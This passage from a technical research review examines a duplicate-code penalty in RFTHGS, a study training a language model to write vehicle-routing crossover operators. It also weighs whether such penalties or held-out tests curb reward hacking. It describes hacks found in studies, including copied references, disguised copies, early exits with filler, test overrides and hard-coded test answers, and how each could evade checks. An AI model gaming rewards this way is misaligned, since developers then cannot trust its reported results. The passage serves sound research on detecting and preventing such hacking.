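2. A crossover operator combines them into a new plan.
3. A local search makes small changes to the new plan, such as moving a customer to another route, until no such change shortens it.
4. The new plan joins the population. When the population gets too large, the planner removes duplicate plans first, then those that add least to its quality and variety.

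This method is called hybrid genetic search. Its last step removes duplicate route plans, and this removal is unrelated to the penalty for copied code.

Zhu and colleagues' model rewrote the crossover operator. PyVRP's standard operator, selective route exchange, sorts each parent's routes by their direction from the centre of all the customers and selects a few neighbouring routes in each parent. It then shifts the two selections to reduce the number of customers that would drop out of the plan, and replaces the first parent's selection with the second's. According to PyVRP's *Crossover operators*, the result is often still incomplete, and a later search has to repair it.

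A new crossover operator can probably change the final routes only a little. *Neural Networks for Local Search and Crossover in Vehicle Routing* (2022) explains that crossover mainly supplies promising starting points, which the local search then improves. In PyVRP, the local search takes 80% to 90% of the running time.

### How the training worked

Zhu and colleagues started from a Qwen reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. At each training step, the model answered 16 prompts 16 times each, for a total of 256 operators. The prompt contained a complete C++ file and instructions to make one small, reliable modification to improve the routes. The model had to consider at least three ideas, choose one, and write out the whole file with a comment marking every change. One of the rules was "DO NOT copy the original code".

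The training software compiled each operator into PyVRP and ran the planner for 800 iterations on each of 30 fixed problem instances, each with at most 400 nodes (the depot and the customers). Each training step involved up to 7,680 planner runs. Recompiling only the changed file and the code that depends on it cut compilation time by about three-quarters.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1 |
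| Compiles and runs, but copies an example | −0.9 |
| Compiles but fails to run, for example by timing out | −0.8 |
| Compiles, runs and is not a copy | Relative improvement over the expert operator, but at least −0.7 |

The relative improvement is

(expert operator's result − new operator's result) ÷ expert operator's result,

where a lower result is better. Zhu and colleagues define the result only as an average over the instances. It could be the total distance or the gap, which is the percentage by which a plan is longer than the best one known. The difference matters for the size of the reward. If an operator lowers the gap from 1.85% to 1.67%, the total distance falls by only about 0.2%, for a reward of 0.002. Measured on the gap itself, the same improvement earns about 0.1.

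Without the penalty, a copy of the expert operator would earn a reward of exactly 0, provided the planner makes the same random choices in both runs. That is high on this scale, because only a real improvement earns more. Copying also carries almost no risk, since the copied code is known to compile and run, while a modified operator may fail to compile, crash, or make the routes slightly longer.

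Zhu and colleagues update the model's parameters with DAPO, the GRPO variant introduced earlier, which computes advantages in the same way. DAPO limits how far one update can change the probability of each piece of text, and they set the limit at 28% for increases and 20% for decreases. The looser limit on increases encourages variety by letting promising but unlikely outputs become common faster. Any variety in the trained model's operators could therefore come from this setting, the duplicate penalty, or both.

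### What the cache stores and what counts as a copy

In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues describe the store of programs as a buffer that penalises duplicate generations, which suggests that it records what the model writes. In the method section, however, they describe it as a cache of the syntax trees of the example operators in the prompt. Those examples come from expert code and from the model's own earlier outputs.

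A cache of the prompt's examples would do little to prevent mode collapse. The model could keep writing the same good operator and earn the full reward each time, unless that operator had become an example. Penalising this repetition would require a buffer of the model's own outputs.

The published pseudocode doesn't show which version the study used, because it has no step for checking or updating a cache. The prompt template has room for only one program, although the method section refers to several examples.

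Zhu and colleagues also give no threshold for how similar two programs must be to count as copies. They say only that the penalty applies when there is a "substantial match" between the syntax trees. Choosing a threshold is unusually difficult here because the prompt asks for a small change to a long file, so an honest answer and a copy look almost the same.

Zhu and colleagues print in full an answer that illustrates the problem. According to the model's reasoning, the code in the prompt sorted routes by the absolute value of their angle. This made routes at 80 and −80 degrees neighbours in the list, although they lie on opposite sides of the map. The model removed the absolute values, which moved the two routes far apart. Routes just either side of 180 degrees are now at opposite ends of the list, but they still count as neighbours because the operator treats the list as a circle.

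The change affects one comparison in a file of more than 150 lines. Almost any similarity measure would put the two files at least 95% alike, so a 90% threshold would have penalised this answer as a copy. The rule must require a nearly exact match to avoid penalising it. Such a rule still catches a copy whose only change is a comment claiming a modification, but a copy with a trivial code change would probably avoid the penalty and receive the same reward of 0 as the expert operator.

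The printed answer may not be new. The function it changes is called `sortByAscAngle`, and a comment later in the file describes a sort by ascending angle, which is what the code does after the change. The absolute values may therefore have come from one of the model's earlier edits, in which case the answer only restored the expert's version. A cache that held only the program in the current prompt would not flag the answer as a copy. Zhu and colleagues do not report how well this operator performed.

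### What the penalty does within a group

The effect of a penalty depends on the other programs in the group, because training uses advantages instead of raw rewards. Suppose 14 of the 16 programs fail to compile. Another is an honest operator that does slightly worse than the expert's and earns −0.01. The last is a copy, which earns 0 without the penalty. The mean reward is then −0.876 and the standard deviation is 0.329, so the copy has an advantage of 0.876 ÷ 0.329 = 2.66. The honest operator has an advantage of 2.63, so training reinforces the two almost equally.

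The first row of the table shows this case, and the others show the effect of a −0.9 penalty in different groups.

| Other programs in the group | Reward of the copy | Advantage of the copy | Advantage of the honest operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 honest, 14 that do not compile | 0 | 2.66 | 2.63 |
| 1 honest, 14 that do not compile | −0.9 | 0.13 | 3.85 |
| 1 honest, 14 that compile but crash | −0.9 | −0.74 | 3.84 |
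| 15 that do not compile | −0.9 | 3.87 | none |
| 15 that compile but crash | −0.9 | −3.87 | none |

When the group contains an honest operator that runs, the penalty removes nearly all of the copy's advantage and shifts it to that operator. When the other programs don't compile, the copy's advantage stays slightly positive, because its reward of −0.9 is still above the group's mean of −0.93.

If nothing else in the group compiles, the penalty makes no difference, because the copy's advantage is 3.87 whether its reward is 0 or −0.9.

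How often this happens depends on how many programs compile. Zhu and colleagues do not report the rate for their model before training, but when they gave the task to GPT-4o, three of 16 operators compiled. At that rate, the other 15 programs in a group would all fail to compile about 4% of the time. At a rate of 5%, all 15 would fail about 46% of the time. The problem is therefore greatest at the start of training, if the model can barely write valid code. Zhu and colleagues report that rewards were mostly low during this stage, while the model was learning to write code that compiles.

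Reinforcing copies early in training may help, because every correct answer must reproduce most of the file, so a model that learns to copy accurately has learned part of the task. This is a reason to rank copies above programs that don't compile, as long as the model later finds genuine changes that earn a higher reward.

Ranking copies below programs that crash is harder to justify, since this can reinforce broken code. As the reward is written, a copied operator gets −0.9 if it runs and −0.8 if it fails, so the model can raise its reward by breaking a copy. CALM, the heuristic-design project described above, ranks copies above crashes.

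If all 16 programs in a group are copies, each earns −0.9, every advantage is zero, and the group has no effect on training. Training would therefore not discourage a model that always copied. DAPO normally replaces groups in which every answer gets the same result, but Zhu and colleagues turned this feature off. They argued that their rewards vary enough for every kind of result to be informative.

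The penalty can also hide small improvements later in training. Suppose 15 of 16 operators match the expert's result, one shortens the distance by 0.2%, and none is a copy. The better operator gets a reward of 0.002 and an advantage of 3.87, while each of the others has an advantage of −0.26. If one of the 15 is replaced by a flagged copy, the better operator's advantage falls to 0.27 and those of the other 14 rise to 0.26. The update then mostly teaches the model not to copy, and barely distinguishes the better operator from the 14 that matched the expert.

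If the reward measures the gap instead of the distance, the same improvement earns about 0.1 and has an advantage of 0.68 instead of 0.23. One program that fails to compile has much the same effect as one flagged copy, so small improvements are easiest to learn once nearly all the programs run and few are copies.

### How much the routes improved

For the final test, Zhu and colleagues sampled 16 operators from the trained model and reported the results of the best one. The table shows the average gap to the best-known plans, and its last column gives the results for a second model, trained with a simpler reward. The test problems come from the same public collection as the 30 training instances, which makes the results for the sizes used in training harder to interpret.

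| Problem size (nodes) | Expert, 800 iterations | RFTHGS, 800 | Expert, 1,000 iterations | RFTHGS, 1,000 | Simpler reward, 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–199 | 0.62% | 0.70% | 0.55% | 0.52% | 0.83% |
| 200–399 | 1.85% | 1.67% | 1.66% | 1.62% | 1.78% |
| 400–599 | 1.95% | 1.83% | 1.81% | 1.76% | 1.92% |
| 600–799 | 2.62% | 2.59% | 2.43% | 2.35% | 2.64% |
| 800–1,000 | 2.32% | 2.24% | 2.22% | 2.17% | 2.30% |

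RFTHGS beat the expert operator in nine of the ten comparisons. It lost on the smallest problems at 800 iterations, where its gap was 0.70% and the expert's was 0.62%. That setting should have favoured RFTHGS, because its training used 800 iterations and included problems of this size.

The operator also helped on problems with up to 1,000 nodes, more than twice the size of any in training, and when the planner ran for longer. This suggests that it was not a trick that worked only on the 30 training instances.

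The gains are small, however. The largest, 0.18 percentage points, would shorten a 1,000-kilometre plan by less than 2 kilometres. Running the planner for longer achieves more. The expert operator at 1,000 iterations did better than RFTHGS at 800 in every size class, although by only 0.01 or 0.02 points in three of the five.

All these runs were short. The expert operator's 800 iterations took between 12 seconds and 2 minutes on average, depending on the problem size. Wouda and colleagues ran PyVRP on the same collection for between about 4 and 40 minutes per problem, and its average gap was 0.22%. PyVRP's *Benchmarks* lists similar gaps of 0.24% and 0.25% for two versions from 2024. When the planner searches for that long, a better operator can reduce the gap much less. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether their operator still improves results in long runs.

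Some of the differences could also be due to chance, because hybrid genetic search makes many random choices and even a useless change to the operator can lead to slightly better or worse routes. Wouda and colleagues averaged over ten random seeds, the numbers that determine those choices. Zhu and colleagues report neither results from several seeds nor a margin of error, and they state in their prompt that the evaluation uses a fixed seed. A difference of 0.03 points could easily be luck. Luck is less likely to explain all the results, because their direction is consistent, but the 800- and 1,000-iteration tests use the same problems and are not independent.

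The running times show little sign that the operator exploits the iteration limit. The reward formula has no term for running time, so the operator could in principle find better routes by doing more work in each iteration. At 800 iterations, RFTHGS was about 5% slower than the expert operator in the three smaller size classes, more than the 3% that the prompt allows. At 1,000 iterations, it ranged from 4% faster to 2% slower. These mixed results look more like timing noise than an exploit.

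Zhu and colleagues write that RFTHGS outperforms all the other methods "by a substantial margin". This is true of some of them, such as ReEvo, an earlier system that prompts a language model to design heuristics and had gaps of at least 72%. But the unmodified PyVRP already beats ReEvo by nearly as much, so most of that margin comes from the planner itself. The comparison with the expert operator is more informative, and there the margins are small.

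The final results also omit the untrained Qwen model. Since Zhu and colleagues selected the best of 16 operators, an untrained model might have produced a similar improvement by luck. OpenAI's o4-mini, which they did not train, beat the expert operator in two of the five size classes at 800 iterations but did worse in the other three.

The compilation rate is the clearest evidence that training worked. All 16 of the trained model's operators compiled, compared with nine from OpenAI's o3 and three each from GPT-4o and o4-mini.

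### What the reward comparison tested

The preprint's one experiment on the reward compares two ways of scoring honest operators. The simpler version gives 1 to any operator that beats the expert's and 0 to any that runs but does worse. Copies earn −0.9 in both versions, so the comparison does not measure the penalty's effect.

The original reward gave better results in all five size classes. Zhu and colleagues explain that, under the simpler reward, every operator that beats the expert's earns the same. Once every operator in a group beats the expert's, all advantages are zero and the model stops learning. In their results, the original reward led by 0.13 and 0.11 points in the two smallest classes and by 0.05 and 0.06 in the two largest, which contradicts their claim that it helps most on larger problems.

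The simpler reward is better at picking out a rare improvement, which could matter when some programs are copies. In the earlier group with one flagged copy, one better operator and 14 that change nothing, the better operator would earn 1 instead of 0.002. Its advantage would be 2.96 instead of 0.27, assuming that ties with the expert earn 0. The original reward, however, can still rank operators after improvements become common. The results suggest that this mattered more in this project, although each version has only one reported result.

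### How often the model copied

Zhu and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that the cache discourages plagiarism and promotes diversity, but the preprint's experiments measure neither effect. They include no run without the cache, no count of copied operators before or during training, and no measure of how much the operators differ from one another.

The training curve is indirect evidence that, by around step 200, the model seldom wrote copies that the cache could recognise. The average reward rose smoothly and passed 0, the expert operator's level, at about that step. Flagged copies earn −0.9, so the average could be above 0 only if they were rare. If the honest operators averaged 0.1, fewer than 10% of all programs could have been flagged copies, and if they averaged 0.002, fewer than one in 400.

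This does not mean the cache was responsible. The model may never have copied much, since the prompt told it not to, or it may have stopped because genuine changes began to earn more reward. It may also have learned to disguise some of its copies. A disguised copy earns about 0, so a mixture of disguised copies and real improvements could still average above the expert's level.

Disguised or accidental copies may be common on this task, judging by the results from the untrained OpenAI models. The best operators from GPT-4o and o3 had the same gaps as the expert operator, to two decimal places, in all five size classes and at both iteration counts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these models often made many changes but none that helped. Since even a harmful change would normally alter the results slightly, the selected operators probably behaved exactly like the original, even though the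 models were told to modify it.

A syntax-tree comparison could easily miss such operators. CALM's rule, which treats identical performance as a sign of copying, would catch them. It would add little computation here because the training software already measures each operator's performance on 30 problems.

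## Do penalties for repeated code reduce reward hacking?

No published study seems to have measured how a penalty for repeated code affects the rate of reward hacking in a code-writing model. The closest evidence comes from studies that reward varied solutions and count how many problems the model solves, and from a few that measure hacking on other tasks or with other rewards. These studies suggest that a duplicate penalty can stop a model from resubmitting a known program, but not from using a trick that works in many different programs.

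### What the diversity studies measured

Training on correctness alone tends to make a model repeat itself. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Pass@k* using JPlag, a code plagiarism detector that compares the structure of two programs and largely ignores variable names, layout and comments. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on MBPP, a set of short entry-level tasks, and on two sets of contest problems, Code-Contest and TACO. In 2,745 comparisons of a model's programs for the same problem before and after training, correctness-only training made the programs more alike in 57% and more varied in 36%.

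Le Bronnec and colleagues then added variety to the reward. For a group of programs written for one prompt,

group reward = number of correct programs + λ × (1 − average similarity between pairs),

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and λ sets the weight of the variety term. Each program's credit for variety is the amount by which the group's variety would fall without it. Suppose four sorting programs all pass their tests, three of them are copies of one another, and the fourth has nothing in common with them. The group's variety is 0.5. Without the fourth program it would be 0, so that program gets a credit of 0.5. Without one of the copies it would be 0.67, so each copy gets −0.17.

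The duplicate penalty works against the hack if the three copies are lookup programs and the fourth program actually sorts, but it favours the hack by the same amount if the three copies sort and the fourth is a lookup program.

The table shows pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten sampled programs is correct.

| Model and reward | MBPP | Code-Contest | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 82.4% | 31.5% | 39.8% |
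| Qwen3-4B, with variety | 98.9% | 35.3% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, correctness only | 88.0% | 33.5% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with variety | 98.5% | 35.8% | 55.5% |
| Olmo3-7B, correctness only | 84.1% | 29.0% | 45.5% |
| Olmo3-7B, with variety | 95.0% | 30.1% | 46.5% |

The gains on MBPP are large even for single programs. Qwen3-4B's pass rate rose from 72.4% to 93.2%, and five repeated runs averaged 89.8%. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the model's choice of words, did not help. Training on variety alone produced very different programs, but few of them worked.

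Le Bronnec and colleagues do not report a hack rate. They checked whether the model had padded its programs to look different, and found that lengths had barely changed. They also acknowledge that their method may exploit incomplete tests. After training with the variety term, Qwen3-8B's passing programs for an MBPP problem fell into the equivalent of 81 equally common clusters, compared with 17 after correctness-only training. That is a large number for an entry-level function, so some of the variety may be contrived, and some may come from programs that pass the tests without solving the task.

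Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, explain why repetition increases during training. When the reward is pass-or-fail, GRPO gives every correct answer in a group the same advantage, A. A form of solution that appears n times therefore receives nA in total, while a form that appears once receives only A. The common form then appears more often in later groups and receives even more credit.

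Cao and colleagues' method, Cue-GRPO, sorts correct answers into clusters by the techniques they use and multiplies each answer's advantage by a weight proportional to (cluster size)^(−α), scaled so that the weights average 1. The total weight of a cluster of n answers is therefore proportional to n^(1−α). Setting α = 0 gives ordinary GRPO, and setting α = 1 gives every cluster the same total weight. They used α = 0.8, which changes the shares for clusters of four, two and one answers from 57%, 29% and 14% to 38%, 33% and 29%.

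The same arithmetic applies to hacks, because training counts a successful hack as correct. In a group of 16 programs with eight failures, seven copies of one honest solution and one hack, GRPO gives each of the eight passing programs an advantage of 1.00. Rarity weighting with α = 0.8 raises the hack's advantage to 3.23 and lowers each honest copy's to 0.68. If the group has seven copies of the hack and one honest solution, the honest solution gets the 3.23. Rarity weighting therefore slows the spread of a hack that is already common but speeds up the spread of one that has just appeared. Cao and colleagues cap the weights at 3 and cancel the extra weight of some one-member clusters, which would limit the effect.

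The method was tested on mathematics, not code, and the main results include no hack rate. On 90 problems from the AIME competition, the chance that at least one of 256 answers was correct rose from 47.8% to 52.2%. In a separate comparison, assigning answers to clusters at random produced about 40% of the gain, so part of the benefit does not come from recognising repeated methods.

Another approach uses a replay buffer, which stores different solutions to train the model on them rather than to penalise repeats. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, kept one verified example of each distinct solution and trained the model on all of them equally. This is meant to preserve rare solutions, which ordinary training reinforces less and less as they appear in fewer groups. In one 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary training cut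 the number of Python problems solved in more than one way from 73 of 128 to as few as 22. For a smaller model, the best version of replay raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 90%, averaged over five kinds of task.

The main results here also don't include a hack rate. Like any replay buffer, this one would keep replaying a hack that passed the verifier, and it would do so as often as it replays each legitimate solution.

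Search-Value Credit comes closest to a duplicate penalty. *From Search to Signal* (Yuan, Zhou and Tang, 2026) built it on CALM, the heuristic-design project described above. The search keeps a set of heuristics with different scores. If a new heuristic scores within 0.0000001 of one already in the set, the search rejects it and the model gets a reward of 0, the same as for a crash. Accepted heuristics get a higher reward if the search is likely to use them in later prompts.

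Under the RFTHGS reward, a copy gets the largest possible advantage if every other program in its group fails to compile. Search-Value Credit solves this problem, so a group with one copy and 15 crashes has no effect on training. However, identical responses within a group can still share the credit when the search accepts one of them.

Search-Value Credit had the best average result of six training set-ups on three of four optimisation tasks, with seven runs each. Its lead over the strongest alternative was small enough to be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues report no hack rate among these results, and their comparison of final results does not isolate the effect of the rule for duplicates.

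A fixed store has one technical advantage over a variety bonus within the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, proved that GRPO cancels much of such a bonus. A program that differs from the rest also raises the variety scores of the others, which raises the group mean and so lowers its own advantage. In a group of K programs, a bonus based on pairs keeps only

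(K − 2) ÷ (2(K − 1))

of its intended weight, which is nothing in a group of two, a third in a group of four and 47% in a group of 16. The credit rule of Le Bronnec and colleagues avoids this loss. So does a store that stays fixed while the software scores a group, because a match then changes only one program's reward.

### Studies that also measured hacking

The most direct test of a copying penalty comes from research on search engines. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries and rewarded it when the engine ranked relevant documents highly. The original queries already worked well, so the model learned to return them unchanged. The researchers call this reward hacking, and it closely resembles returning the expert's code in RFTHGS. They tried a new prompt, then added a penalty of 0.02 for an exact copy.

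| Training | Unchanged queries | Search quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows an unchanged query | 49.1% | 0.671 |
| Prompt that encourages rewriting | 4.9% | 0.694 |
| Same encouraging prompt, plus the penalty | 0.2% | 0.692 |

The revised prompt removed most of the copying, and the penalty removed nearly all of the rest. Wang and colleagues did not test the penalty with the original prompt, so its effect on its own is unknown. They also counted a query as rewritten if it differed at all from the original, so a model could pass by changing one word.

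The closest evidence on hacks that involve more than copying comes from a study of regulations. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, took real rules whose loopholes regulators had later closed, removed the fixes, and trained a model to write plans that scored well in a simulation of the original rules. They measured what share of the known loopholes the model rediscovered. On three sets of rules, they also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's outputs are.

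| Temperature | Share of known loopholes found |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 (the default) | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 |

More random sampling found more loopholes. An entropy bonus had no consistent effect: the results were 0.63, 0.73 and 0.67 as its strength increased. These differences are small. The fall from 0.70 to 0.57 is probably about four loopholes out of 30. The measure also counts different loopholes, not how often the model exploits them. A model that used the same loophole in every plan would score low despite a hack rate of 100%.

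*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) also concludes that more diverse sampling does not prevent reward hacking. It trained models on code with intrinsic rewards, which come from the model's own outputs instead of from tests. With one of these rewards, higher sampling temperatures lowered final accuracy on LiveCodeBench. A KL penalty did help. But random sampling is a weaker intervention than penalising copies, and a model can game an intrinsic reward without exploiting a test.

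*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) gives a theoretical argument for variety. It showed that adding an entropy term, which rewards randomness, can protect a policy against some changes in the reward. In one experiment, an agent chose repeatedly between options with noisy payoffs. Training with and without the entropy term did equally well on average reward, but only training with it did well on worst-case reward.

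Suppose an honest sort and the lookup program both earn a reward of 1. Ordinary training may settle on the lookup program alone, while a strong entropy term would keep both in use, so the model would hack about half the time instead of always. This limits the damage if the developers chose the wrong reward, but it would also preserve the hack in a model that would otherwise have settled on the honest program. The experiments did not involve language models.

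### One program or many

Whether a duplicate penalty works depends on how many different ways a hack can be written. A copy of the reference solution has only one version, apart from small edits, and developers can add it to the buffer before training starts. Every exact copy then receives the penalty, including the first.

A penalty for repeated code is easier to avoid when a program ends early. If a program signals success and quits on its first line, the rest of the file never runs and can contain anything. With 20 optional lines of filler, each present or absent, there are more than a million versions, so a store of past programs would rarely contain an exact match.

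The penalty could even favour such a hack. Suppose a task has 20 recognisably different honest solutions, a program scores 1 when it is new and −0.5 when it matches the store, and the store lasts for the whole run. Over 100 appearances of the task, honest solutions would score 1 at most 20 times and −0.5 at least 80 times, for an average of at most −0.2, while early exits with fresh filler would average 1.

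A looser matching rule could match early exits regardless of the code that follows them. But that rule would detect early exits directly, so it could penalise the first one as well as repeats. Checking for repetition is useful mainly when the developers don't know what the hack looks like, and then the rule has to match similar hacks without the developers specifying which features to compare.

This reasoning gives different answers for the six types of shortcut described earlier.

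The penalty is best suited to discouraging resubmission, because the model copies a program or file that the task supplies. Even shuffled sample submissions may be detectable, because the model may reuse the same short shuffling program even though the predictions differ each time.

Programs that special-case the visible tests store different answers for each task, so the penalty can work against them only within a task. A single task may produce enough repeats for this to matter, since Le Bronnec and colleagues' training schedule produced about 480 programs for each MBPP problem. However, the model can vary the code by writing the lookup as a table, a chain of conditions or a formula that happens to fit.

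Developers usually have the existing solutions that a model finds, so they can store them and compare the model's code against them. A close match would be strong evidence of copying for a large feature, but weak evidence for a one-line bug fix, since an honest programmer might well write the same line. Exact matching would also miss code that the model copied from a parallel folder and then edited to fix the resulting errors. Removing the leaked copies, as Zhang and colleagues did, does not require distinguishing copied fixes from independently written ones.

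Interfering with the check is usually a strategy that can be coded in different ways, as with early exits. One exception is the configuration file that makes failing tests appear to pass. The file can be nearly the same on every task, so software that compared each file separately could recognise it even when the solution was new. A model under this penalty might then learn to vary the file.

When a program uses a trick to falsify a performance measurement, comparing whole programs would mostly compare the code around the trick. Lowering the similarity threshold enough to catch the trick would also flag legitimate programs that share ordinary code.

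The penalty might help when a model settles for partial credit, even though the programs are not fraudulent. Penalising the model for resubmitting a partly correct program unchanged would make a riskier rewrite more attractive, but a trivial edit would avoid the penalty.

### Disguised copies

The most obvious objection is that a model can change a copy just enough to avoid a match. It doesn't need to plan this, because training reinforces copies that happen to differ enough to escape the penalty and so score higher than the others.

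Baronio and colleagues' kernel-writing models copied the reference implementation, wrapped it or inherited from it, even though there was no duplicate penalty to avoid. Comparing whole syntax trees would catch a plain copy, but catching a wrapped one may require searching for the reference inside the larger program. A class that inherits the reference's method need not contain any of the reference's code, so no similarity measure would detect it.

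Better matching can partly solve the problem of disguised duplicates. In an example from Le Bronnec and colleagues, JPlag gave two programs with different variable names a similarity of 1.00, while a comparison of their words gave 0.45. Comparing measured performance, as CALM and Search-Value Credit do, would catch most disguised duplicates, but it works less well when scores are noisy, as with kernel runtimes.

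In RFTHGS, a copy disguised to avoid the duplicate penalty earns a reward of about 0, and a real improvement earns slightly more, so training should favour improvements once the model can find them. Before then, a disguised copy may earn the highest reward in its group.

### Tasks with few correct programs

A second objection is that many tasks have only a few sensible solutions, so the penalty will fall on honest programs. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) offers some support. An entropy bonus improved results on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, but worsened them on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. On other datasets, the bonus worked better where problems had many correct solutions, and penalising entropy worked better where they had few. The slight fall in search quality in *SAGE* may have the same cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that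 the penalty forced changes to queries that were already as good as possible, although the fall was only 0.002 and could be chance.

The JPlag results suggest the opposite, since the largest gains came on MBPP, which has the shortest tasks. This is probably because the penalty is small. In a group of n programs, the credit for variety always stays between -2/n and 2/n. With the 32 programs per group used in that study, the limit is 0.0625, or 0.375 at the highest weight tested. A correct program earns at least 1 more than an incorrect one, so it still scores higher however often the model repeats it. In RFTHGS, by contrast, a copy ranks below a program that crashes.

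With a mild penalty, a repeated honest solution would still score well above a failed honest attempt. So would a hack that passes the tests, even if the model repeated it in every group, because it counts as correct. A penalty strong enough to push a repeated hack below a failure would do the same to a repeated honest solution, unless the software could tell them apart.

Storing only the prompt's examples avoids most of this conflict, because the model is supposed to write something different from them and an honest answer should seldom match one. The conflict returns if the store also includes the model's own programs, or if the task requires a very small edit, as in RFTHGS.

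### Pressure towards new exploits

The last objection is that a model that can't repeat one hack may switch to another. A model rewarded for variety can also learn to pursue variety instead of correctness. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) notes that on hard problems the variety reward is much easier to get than the correctness reward. Its method therefore caps the variety reward, reduces its weight during training, and gives it only for correct answers. Limiting the reward to correct answers helps only if the correctness check is sound, because a hack that passes the check would also receive the variety reward.

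In the regulation study, the penalty applied to strategies. After each round of training, Liu and colleagues wrote a new rule against every exploit that had succeeded, and any plan that broke a rule earned 0. They ran this for 100 rounds on five sets of regulations. The model still found 64 loopholes in the regulations on drug patents and 65 in those on airline tickets. Later plans often kept the old mechanism and changed the wording to comply with the new rule.

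The rules did seem to make exploitation less rewarding, since scores peaked early in four of the five cases. But the model could read the rules in its prompt, whereas a model can't see what a duplicate-penalty buffer contains. Liu and colleagues also do not report a training run without the added rules, so the penalty may not have caused the search for new loopholes, many of which the model might have found anyway.

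Code models can also switch hacking methods. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on an arithmetic task, where they learned to override the test. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, these models hard-coded answers to the visible tests instead. One 7-billion-parameter model's hack rate there rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. A buffer full of programs that override tests would not have matched the programs with hard-coded answers. In the djinn experiments, models trained on some exploits could also use others.

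A penalty for repeated code pushes the model towards new exploits, but also towards honest solutions it has not tried. Which it finds first depends on the task. If the model is able to write a correct program, penalising a known hack may be enough to steer it there. If the task is too hard or its tests are faulty, the model is more likely to find a new exploit, and the penalty mainly changes which hack it learns.

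## Do held-out evaluation instances reduce it, or only reveal it?

An instance is one test or problem, such as a list to sort or a set of customers to visit. Instances hidden from the model can reduce reward hacking if they affect the reward, mainly by removing the incentive to special-case the visible tests. If they never affect the reward, they can only reveal the hacking, because training would go the same way without them. Neither kind helps against a shortcut that works on every instance, such as returning a correct reference solution unchanged.

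### Hidden, fresh and held-out instances

Developers use unseen instances in three ways:

- Hidden instances are missing from the prompt, but their results feed the reward. The same set often serves for the whole training run.
- Fresh instances also feed the reward, but the training software draws new ones at every step.
- Held-out instances never feed the reward. Developers use them only to check the outcome.

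Papers use different names for held-out tests. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, show the model up to three tests per programming problem and call the rest hidden. These hidden tests serve only as a check, so they are held-out in the sense used here.

If the reward in the sorting task also depends on a hidden list, such as [9, 7, 8], the lookup program fails on it and training discourages the program. If the developers use that list only for evaluation, the program keeps earning the full reward, but they see a high visible score and a low held-out score.

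In seven of ten runs with the same settings in *hacktrace* (2026), the final model passed the visible tests at least 90% of the time but passed all the tests only 1.7% of the time. Anyone who watched only the visible score would have thought training had worked.

The table applies the three practices to the six types of shortcut described earlier.

| Shortcut | Hidden instances | Fresh instances | Held-out instances |
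|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering with the check | No effect | No effect | Reveal it only if a protected checker runs them |
| Special-casing the visible tests | Remove most of the benefit | Remove most of the benefit | Usually reveal it |
| Finding the answer | No effect | No effect | Do not reveal it, because the recovered code works |
| Deceiving a performance measurement | Little effect | Prevent replayed results if every timed run has new inputs | Reveal it only if the measurement also changes |
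| Settling for partial credit | No effect | No effect | Show a partial score, as the visible tests do |
| Resubmitting something known to score | No effect | No effect | Do not reveal a copied reference, which works on any instance |

All three practices change the inputs, but a program that tampers with the checker changes the reported result. A program that exits early and signals success can pass any test. If the same exposed checker runs the held-out tests, the program will get a perfect score on both those and the training tests.

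*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* avoided this problem by using a separate checker. The researchers trained models for 500 steps on a reward from a vulnerable checker and audited their submissions with a strict one. The strict checker's results did not affect the reward, so they revealed hacks without discouraging them.

Hidden tests can also remove the benefit of a shortcut without removing the habit, as the rise in hard-coding after COBALT's training showed.

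### Why a fixed hidden set still leaks

A model can adapt to instances it never sees, because every reward carries some information about which programs do well on them. If thousands of programs are scored on the same few instances, some will do well by luck.

Suppose that k programs are equally good, and that each one's score is its average result on the same n instances. Let s be the noise per instance, meaning the standard deviation of a program's result on one instance around its true average. The error in a program's score then has a standard deviation of σ = s/√n. If the errors e₁, …, eₖ are normally distributed, then for any positive number t,

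exp(t × E[max e]) ≤ E[exp(t × max e)] ≤ k × exp(t²σ²/2),

where E means the expected value. The last step holds because the largest of k positive terms cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max e] ≤ (ln k)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln k)/σ, so

expected advantage of the luckiest program ≤ s × √(2 ln k / n).

RFTHGS scored 256 programs per step on 30 instances, or 51,200 programs over 200 steps, which puts the limit at about 0.85s. Using ten times as many instances would lower the limit to 0.27s, while doubling the number of programs would raise it only to 0.88s.

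The calculation assumes that the instances are a random sample of the problems that matter, that the errors are roughly normal, and that nobody used earlier scores to write later programs. The programs' errors need not be independent. If they were independent, the expected advantage would be a little under 0.8s, and smaller for programs that behave alike.

Each training update makes many programs slightly more or less probable rather than picking the luckiest one, so one lucky score has a limited effect. But later programs depend on earlier scores, which violates the last assumption and can make the bias larger than the formula allows.

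Fresh instances weaken this effect because chance favors different programs at each step. A useless change that happens to help on 30 fixed instances will earn a higher reward every time the model makes it. With 30 new instances per step, 200 steps would cover 6,000 instances, and the noise in the average result would fall from 0.18s to 0.013s.

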